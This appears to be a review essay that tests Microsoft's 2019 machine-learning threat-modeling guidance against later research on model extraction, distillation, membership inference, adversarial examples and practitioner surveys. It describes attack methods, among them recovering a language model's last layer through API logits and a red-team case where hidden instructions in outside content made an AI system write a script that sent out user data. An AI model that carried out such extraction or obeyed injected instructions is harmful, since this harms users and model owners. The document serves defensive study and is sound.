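Microsoft advises answering only complete, well-formed queries. Amazon's service treated any missing feature as zero, so an attacker could send one feature at a time and work out its weight. Rejecting incomplete queries would have removed this shortcut and made the attacker work harder. The rule helps much less with a spam filter, because a one-word email is a complete query.

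Rate limits have a similar weakness. At one query a second, copying the Amazon model would take 11 minutes, and 65,000 queries would take only 18 hours. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also stop a mail server from using the filter.

A large customer may not need special queries to copy the model. A mail company that sends the filter a million messages a day to have them filtered gets back a million labelled examples, and it could train its own filter on them. The company that runs the filter can forbid this in its contract, but no control at the API would detect it, because the queries are normal traffic.

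### Why large models are harder to copy exactly

Equation solving doesn't scale to a large language model, which has billions of unknown numbers and passes its input through many layers. The best-known attack on commercial models, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), recovered only the last layer, which multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix to score every token in the model's vocabulary.

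The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, *h*, so the scores can't vary freely. After slightly more than *h* different prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker who notices when this starts learns *h*. The collected scores also reveal the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered this layer from two of its models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They saw no obvious way to recover more than that layer. The attack depended on two API options, one that let callers raise the score of chosen tokens and one that returned probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Returning less detail worked better here than it did for the small models, because an attacker had no cheap way to make up for what was missing.

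Attackers who see only a model's output labels can so far make exact copies of only very small networks. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. When tested on random noise rather than pictures, the copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time.

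Network depth is a serious obstacle to model extraction. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their method inside information that a real attacker would lack, but their copies of two classifiers for small colour photographs agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

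### Distillation through an API

Copying what a large model can do is much easier than copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions, and a competitor can distill a model through its API.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on the outputs of its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill.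 It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but others have since reported similar activity. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation that named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

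The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the agencies' details need some care. There is good evidence of large-scale distillation, but the agencies' claim that it is the core of these companies' development is harder to check.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, but tests of this idea are discouraging. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a smaller model on answers that had gone through one of nine defenses.

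- Paraphrasing the answers as heavily as possible did no harm to the copy's mathematics. It scored 69.4%, against 67.8% with no defense.
- Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones made the copy somewhat worse at conversation but barely affected its mathematics or code.
- Removing the reasoning and returning only the final answer cut the mathematics score to 31.4% but left code unaffected.

The model that learned from these answers was already capable, so part of its score came from earlier training. Jiang also tested only a simple attacker who used every answer as it arrived.

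A more determined attacker would keep training the copy after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added a second stage in which the copy tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the correct ones. The defense they tested, which distorts a model's answers to spoil any copy, worked immediately after distillation. But after the second stage, copies made from mildly distorted answers did almost as well as those made from clean ones. Only heavy distortion did lasting damage to the copies, and it also reduced the original model's performance by 86%.

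Leading companies now show users a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full version. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand such summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained a copy on the result. After a second stage, the copy had improved about as much as it would have from training on the full reasoning. They had the resources to run this second stage only for models with up to three billion parameters, so the effect on a large competitor's model is less certain.

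Earlier tests stopped too soon because they assumed the attacker would do no further training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes the related criticism that distillation defenses are hard to compare because they have no shared threat model. A team choosing a defense should first write down how many accounts the attacker has and what they can do with the model's answers.

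### Resold and stolen access

Banning accounts works poorly when a reseller can supply new ones. The companies that Anthropic accused bought access through resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The model's operator sees the reseller's accounts but not the people using them.

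In 2019, Marshall and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put a "façade" in front of a team's model and turn the model to a different, harmful use. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how this happened to Microsoft. Members of a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login details that had been exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

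The guidance's façade question describes this case well, but strong authentication, the control it recommends for such abuse, was not enough because the group's requests carried real customers' credentials. The question about revoking access promptly is more useful, provided that someone notices the theft. A key that normally checks invoices and suddenly requests thousands of pictures is easy to spot if someone compares each key's current use with its past use. A spending cap on each key would also limit the loss, and customers can set the cap to fit their own business, which they can't do with a limit on the number of queries.

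For the spam filter, a façade would probably be the draft-testing service for bulk mailers that the team already worried about. The team could look for keys that submit many slightly different versions of one message. Someone would have to review the matches, because ordinary mail also contains many near-duplicates, such as newsletters that address each reader by name.

### Stolen weight files

Marshall and colleagues ask what would happen if someone stole the model, but their entry on model stealing covers only copying through queries, not an employee or intruder copying the file of weights. Querying a large model yields an imitation at best, but a thief with the file has the model itself and can look for inputs that fool it, or try to extract its training data, without sending the owner any queries.

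Microsoft's 2023 classification suggests that it may have thought the SDL's ordinary rules on file access already covered this. The gap still matters for setting priorities, because a team that read only the 2019 list might spend weeks on rounding scores while every engineer could download the weights. Weights can spread quickly. After Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, someone posted them publicly within about a week.

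A large model takes longer to copy, which helps a defender somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, long enough for an alarm on outgoing data to be useful. The spam filter's model might fit on a phone, and copying it would take seconds.

### Membership inference and model inversion

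Attackers can use queries not only to copy a model but also to find out whether a person's record was in its training data. This second attack, called membership inference, works because models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The attacker trains similar models on their own data and compares those models' predictions on records that were and weren't used in training. They then use the difference to infer from the target model's predictions whether it was trained on a given record.

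Microsoft's example of this attack is misleading. Both the guidance and Siva Kumar and colleagues state that researchers predicted a patient's main procedure. In the original experiment, reported in Shokri, Stronati and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), the hospital model predicted the procedure. The attacker worked out whether a patient's record had been in the training data, which could reveal that the person had been in hospital.

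Hiding the confidence scores makes membership inference harder but doesn't prevent it. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues gradually altered records and measured how much change it took to flip the model's label. Records from the training data tended to need more change. Their attack did about as well as earlier ones that used confidence scores.

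Model inversion looks for the input that makes the model most confident in a chosen class *c*:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x f_c(x)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the model's confidence that *x* belongs to the class. For the two-feature filter, the answer is a message made up entirely of links in capitals, which gets a spam probability of 0.82. It is the most spam-like message possible, but nobody need ever have sent it.

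A face recognition model is more exposed because each of its classes is one person, so a typical member looks like that person. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers could use a reconstructed face to pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. The researchers who ran that experiment also used a model trained on 332 survey responses about how people like their steak to infer who had admitted to cheating on a partner. For that attack, they already knew other facts about each person.

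Rounding is more useful against the search for a face than against copying. The search depends on many tiny improvements, and an answer rounded to one decimal place hides most of them. Rate limits also help, because the search needs many queries about one person. Neither control helps much against the survey attack, which only has to compare a few possible answers.

### What differential privacy guarantees

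Differential privacy protects the records during training, so it works whatever the attacker later asks. In a common method, the training program limits how much any one record can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set *S* of possible models, the procedure guarantees

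$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds on whether a certain letter was in the spam filter's training data. Their confidence that it was there can't rise above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, however many queries they send.

| *ε* | Highest confidence the attacker can justify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
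| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

With *ε* at 8, the guarantee alone provides almost no protection, though real attacks usually succeed much less often than the limit allows. Lower values reduce accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits, using a slightly looser version of the definition. It got 98.3% right without privacy, 97% with *ε* at 8, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5, where it made about six times as many mistakes as without privacy.

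The spam filter trains every night, so a letter that stays in the training data for 30 nights affects 30 models. If each has an *ε* of 0.1, the worst-case total is 3, and the limit rises from 52.5% to 95%. The filter would also lose accuracy mainly on unusual mail, because if no single report can change the model much, the model learns little about a small clinic whose patients file only a few reports.

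Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The program is perfectly private, but anyone can copy the resulting model with a few queries. A team that wants to keep its users' mail private and stop a competitor from copying its model needs a separate defense for each.

### Adversarial perturbation

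The last attack leaves both the model and its data alone and changes the input. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If an attacker can change every feature of a linear model by at most *δ*, the score can move by as much as

$$\delta \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the two-feature filter, the weights add up to 2.5. A message with a score of 0.4, just on the spam side, would pass if both features fell by slightly more than 0.16, which is a noticeable change. An image model with 10,000 pixels and an average weight of only 0.01 has weights that add up to 100, so changing each pixel by just over 0.4% of its range would have the same effect, and nobody would see it. Neural networks often behave this way over small distances, even though they aren't linear.

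The guidance's minimum time between calls slows an attacker who tests each change to an input on the real model. It has no effect on an attacker who works offline. An attacker who knows the weights can directly calculate a change that will mislead the model, and one who doesn't can work it out on an imitation of the model.

Marshall and colleagues also list defenses inside the model. Researchers now test these against attackers who know exactly how the defense works and design inputs to beat it. Many defenses that had stopped standard attacks failed this test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defenses and found that seven relied mainly on hiding the information attackers use to calculate how to change an input. They got past six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

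| Defense in the 2019 guidance | How it works | Against attackers who know it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Simplifies the input, for example by using fewer colours, and raises an alarm if the answer changes | Fails |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | Trains on altered inputs and smooths the network's internal signals | Helps, but many attacks succeed |
| Certified bounds | Proves that no change below a certain size can raise the error above a limit | Holds within the limit |
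| Monotonic classification | Ensures that adding features never makes an input look safer | Holds against additions only |

Feature squeezing, which flags an input when the model's answers on the original and a simplified copy disagree, had already failed when Microsoft recommended it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues found small changes that fooled the model on both versions of an image, so the answers agreed and the attack went undetected. Their result also casts doubt on another defense in the guidance, which checks which features the model relied on. Marshall and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would have to fool the model and the check at the same time, but attackers can search for one input that does both.

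Feature denoising did better, largely because of the adversarial training used with it. Xie, Wu and colleagues reported in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that their network still classified 42.6% of images correctly under a long attack by someone with full knowledge of the network. The attacker had to cause a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any wrong answer. The network also classified only about 65% of unaltered images correctly, well below an ordinary network of the same design.

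A certified bound can't fail in the same way, because it is a proof. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which the guidance cites, describes a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The paper proves that changing each pixel by up to 10% of its range could not push the network's error rate above 35%. Few products could tolerate so many errors, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. A limit on pixel changes also doesn't help the spam filter's team with messages that contain extra words.

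Monotonic classification fits spam much better. Spammers have long padded their messages with words that usually appear in legitimate mail. If every word can only raise the spam score or leave it unchanged, padding can't help, however many queries the spammer makes. But the filter can no longer treat "meeting" as evidence that a message is legitimate, so it would either block more real mail or let more spam through. Incer and colleagues built a malware detector on this principle in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) and measured a detection rate about 13% lower than an ordinary detector's. A spammer could also still misspell or remove the words that count against a message.

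## Do teams find and fix more threats with such guidance?

Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing for Microsoft in 2019, reported that the company had used their taxonomy of attacks and failures to change its development process across the organisation. They said that every Microsoft engineer building machine learning systems now had a threat model for finding threats before release, and that the staff who handle reported flaws had a standard way to classify them.

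This is good evidence that Microsoft made the guidance part of its official process, but it doesn't show how many teams used the guidance, what threats they found or whether they fixed them. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wrote in the year the guidance came out, which left little time for results.

Siva Kumar and colleagues mention feedback from 23 external partners, as well as from Microsoft's own teams, standards organisations and governments, but it was on the taxonomy, not the questions for design reviews. The main lesson was that developers and lawyers tended to equate attacks on machine learning with familiar ones, such as data theft, so the researchers put more stress on the differences. That probably made the taxonomy clearer, but it is weak evidence that a team using it would find more threats.

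Outside Microsoft, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that tests of threat modeling methods for AI "remain limited", especially in real companies. They had searched the literature in June 2025 and narrowed 337 results to eight studies. The 2019 guidance isn't among the eight. The closest to a test of the guidance is a study by Wilhjelm and Younis, who applied parts of the guidance themselves to an example system. The rest of the evidence is indirect, from studies of similar methods and of the people who might use them.

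### STRIDE in the classroom

The 2019 guidance supplements a process built on STRIDE, so it matters how well STRIDE works by itself. Microsoft routinely used STRIDE on all its products, but when Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen wrote *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, they knew of no earlier study that had measured its costs or effectiveness.

The study's 57 participants were computer science students in the last year of a master's degree. They worked in teams and received about 50 pages of documentation on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They drew a data flow diagram, looked for threats with STRIDE and wrote up what they found. In the first two years of the study, 41 students analysed a version with no security controls. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar system that already checked logins and permissions.

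Scandariato and colleagues measured how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many of the threats they reported were wrong, and how many real threats they missed. They concluded that STRIDE was easy to learn but relatively time-consuming, and that the students missed many threats.

Experienced engineers might have missed fewer threats than the students did. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students would have done worse without STRIDE. But the technique already included prompts in the form of 12 tree diagrams of typical threats, and the system they analyzed involved no machine learning. Microsoft's fifty questions could help a team notice more threats, but they add work to a method that was already slow.

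### Three newer methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods designed for AI to a program at a small or medium-sized company. The program reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Three of its components use language models, which the company gets through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

The researchers did the threat modeling themselves and compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. One risk didn't apply to this system.

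| Risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Requests that use up computing resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply-chain flaws | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
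| Excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaked system instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The two best methods found four of the nine risks. One of these methods, ThreatFinderAI, looks up threats to the assets in a user's drawing.

Missing the supply chain is serious for a company that depends on someone else's model. Following Marshall and colleagues' 2019 instruction to list every outside dependency would probably have revealed that risk. But their guidance doesn't cover prompt injection, which two of the newer methods found.

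The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which risks. They left out doubtful matches, so they may have undercounted what the methods found. The comparison also doesn't count useful findings that aren't on OWASP's list.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and answered a survey. One of them called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and wrote that, without help, the team wouldn't have noticed that data could leak through cloud services. But the developers hadn't used the methods themselves, and the study included no follow-up on whether they fixed anything.

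### Which questions matter to how many teams

Some of Microsoft's questions are irrelevant to some products. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, conducted between 21 April and 6 July 2023. The survey was meant to find out whether the attacks that researchers study would be possible against the systems companies run. The results also give a rough idea of how many teams need each part of the 2019 guidance.

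| Subject of the guidance's questions | What respondents reported in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute to the training data | Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Whether to trust outside models | The team fine-tunes a third-party model | 48.1% |
| Which libraries the product relies on | The team uses open-source code | 88.8% |
| What callers can learn from the model | Outsiders can send queries and see the outputs, but can't reach the training data or the model itself | 32.8% |

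The 6.6% makes poisoning look like a problem for very few teams, but it counts only direct access to the finished dataset. Another 71.6% said outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Within that group, at least 42% took some of the data from public sources, where an outsider might have changed it before the team collected it. They make up about 30% of everyone surveyed:

$$0.716 \times 0.42 \approx 0.30$$

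With the 6.6%, the total is about 37%, so the question of who can contribute to the training data matters to more than a third of these teams. Many of them might have said that no outsider could.

The questions about callers matter less to the 25.1% of respondents who gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. About 16% of all respondents allowed unlimited queries, and about as many allowed fewer than 100. A limit of 100 queries would have stopped Tramèr and colleagues from copying Amazon's model, but it would not have stopped someone from copying the two-feature spam filter.

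Grosse and colleagues also tested whether people who knew more about AI security gave outsiders less access, and found no significant relationship. This is probably because access depends on the product. A company that sells predictions has to answer its customers' queries, even if its engineers know a lot about model stealing. Guidance can still affect how much detail the answers include and whether anyone checks the logs.

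The respondents were mostly in Europe and North America, and 70 of them answered only some of the questions. The survey is also more than three years old. It excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the many companies that now build products on another company's language model. For them, the questions about dependencies and outputs probably matter more than these figures indicate, and the questions about training data probably matter less.

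### Why teams don't defend their models

Many teams never list threats. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defense in place.

Some had heard of the attacks but misunderstood them. One participant, whose company offered its models through an API, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but anyone who could query the API might have been able to use them. Reading the first entry in Microsoft's catalogue could have corrected this mistake.

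Better questions would have helped a participant who worked in banking less. This person expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a client with permission to query a model could attack it without getting past the security team. The participant's team and the security team had never worked on a project together. Microsoft wrote its guidance for a meeting between security engineers and data scientists, so a manager at a company like this would first have to arrange one.

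The people who worked on data were also often separated from those who worked on models. One data scientist received data from clients and simply trained on it. A data engineer knew little about the models colleagues would build from the data. Neither of them could have drawn a complete data flow diagram alone.

Participants also differed on whose job it was to protect a model, naming security staff, IT, web developers and the company's owner. One said that projects left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses", and others wouldn't accept a loss of accuracy. Many would have looked for a ready-made defense in the software they already used, but none knew of one. Marshall had wanted something similar in 2020.

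Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, and their participants were mostly men, aged 23 to 37. The results can't show how common these problems are across the industry. But the job advertisement didn't mention security, so it probably didn't attract only people already interested in the subject. Microsoft's interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also found little readiness, with only six of 28 organisations prepared to assign staff to the problem.

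Other practitioners considered the attacks and dismissed them. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack, four thought someone else was responsible, and nine believed they already had techniques that worked as defenses.

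One participant's company let the public upload images. The participant knew that some users might try to get around the system, but wasn't worried about poisoning because the company hadn't seen much of it. Targeted poisoning is easy to miss, so the company's experience is weak evidence against it.

Bieringer and colleagues also found that some companies had useful defenses for reasons unrelated to security. At three of them, people checked the system's work for such reasons. Researchers who only counted defenses could therefore mistake ordinary quality control for an effect of security guidance.

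*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, reports some of their reasons for dismissing particular attacks. The most common reason for thinking poisoning irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the data. But another respondent said that a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work. A team that asked who could contribute to its training data would have had to include these employees.

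Respondents reported more protective measures, such as documentation and incident response plans, if their organisation had been attacked, expected an attack or had used AI for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. An attack may lead a team to add measures, but a team with more measures may also be better at noticing attacks.

Few respondents had such experience. Twenty-four reported that someone or something had got around their AI systems, but only five clearly described attacks on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that the attack was deliberate. Grosse and Bieringer worked on both surveys and the start-up interviews, so these studies are not fully independent.

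A team may have good reason not to add a special defense against a threat. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the research and the limited evidence of real attacks. It concludes that many threats don't justify the cost and lost accuracy of a more robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a better defense exists outside the model. The spam filter's rule protecting mail from known senders is one such defense. A study of whether guidance works should therefore count it as a success when a team accepts a threat for a good reason.

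### What Microsoft's red team found

A red team attacks its own company's products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products by October 2024.

In one operation, the team used prompts in languages with little training data to find the names of a system's internal functions. It then hid instructions in outside content, which made the system write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent out private user data. The team wrote all of these prompts by hand.

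Another operation found a conventional security flaw in a service that processed video with AI. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems. The developers updated the library and isolated it from the network.

Marshall and colleagues had already included flaws in ordinary software libraries as the last of their eleven threats. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether the video service's developers had used the guidance. The developers may never have considered the threat, or they may have listed it and then failed to keep the library up to date.

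The red team found that simple techniques often worked at least as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to design a harmful input. The 2019 catalogue draws heavily on academic work, including attacks of the latter kind. A team that worked through it from the top could spend a long time on adversarial perturbation before reaching the outdated library. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could do and working backwards to how someone might cause it.

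The red team doesn't report how many flaws it found or compare products with and without a good threat model. The examples show that serious flaws remained in some products, but a red team's job is to find what earlier checks missed, and there might have been more flaws without the guidance.

Microsoft could run a much better test. Suppose specialists agree on 20 important threats to each of a set of products. Product teams using the ordinary process find 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and teams that also use the guidance find 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed in each group is about

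$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 3^2}{(12-10)^2} \approx 35.3$$

That means 36 teams in each group, or 72 in all. Few companies have that many AI products, but Microsoft's red team had already tested more than 100. After six months, someone could count how many of the threats the teams had fixed.

### Checklists and tickets

In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that security policy falls short when people treat it as "a list of requirements to be mechanically checked off". It argued that AI systems are too flexible for that and wanted guidance that each team could adapt. Five months later, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reported that the developers they surveyed wanted structured templates, such as checklists. The developers also asked for short training sessions, clear ownership, and a connection to the ticketing system that assigns and tracks their work.

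The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Microsoft's post also called for templates, automation and clear examples of good work. The developers wanted something that would fit into their existing routine, and didn't suggest that completing a checklist would make a product secure.

Microsoft is right about the danger. The spam filter's team could have answered the question about poisoned data by saying that it monitored the nightly training job. That answer sounds adequate, but the monitoring wouldn't reveal false reports. A fixed list also goes out of date, as the 2019 list did when prompt injection appeared.

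But an open discussion works only if someone present knows what to ask, and nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of these attacks. Even a long, repetitive list can help, as the tool-generated list of 96 threats to Husky AI did.

Tickets address a different problem, where people identify a threat but do nothing about it, as happened with LiteLLM's leaked key. The spam filter's team could avoid this by writing down what has to change and how someone else can check it.

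| Question | Answer that might pass a checklist | More useful ticket |
|---|---|---|
| How would you know if the data were poisoned? | "We monitor training." | Count each day's reports by account, then add a burst of false reports to a test copy and see whether the alarm goes off |
| Could you go back to a clean model? | "We keep backups." | Keep the nightly models and a record of the reports each one used, then restore one |
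| Could you cut off a customer who misuses the service? | "Yes." | Revoke a test key and confirm that it no longer works |

Fifty tickets like these would overwhelm a small team, but it could start with the questions that fit its product. For example, a company that only calls another company's model could skip most questions about training data and focus on what it sends to the model and which actions the model's answers can trigger.
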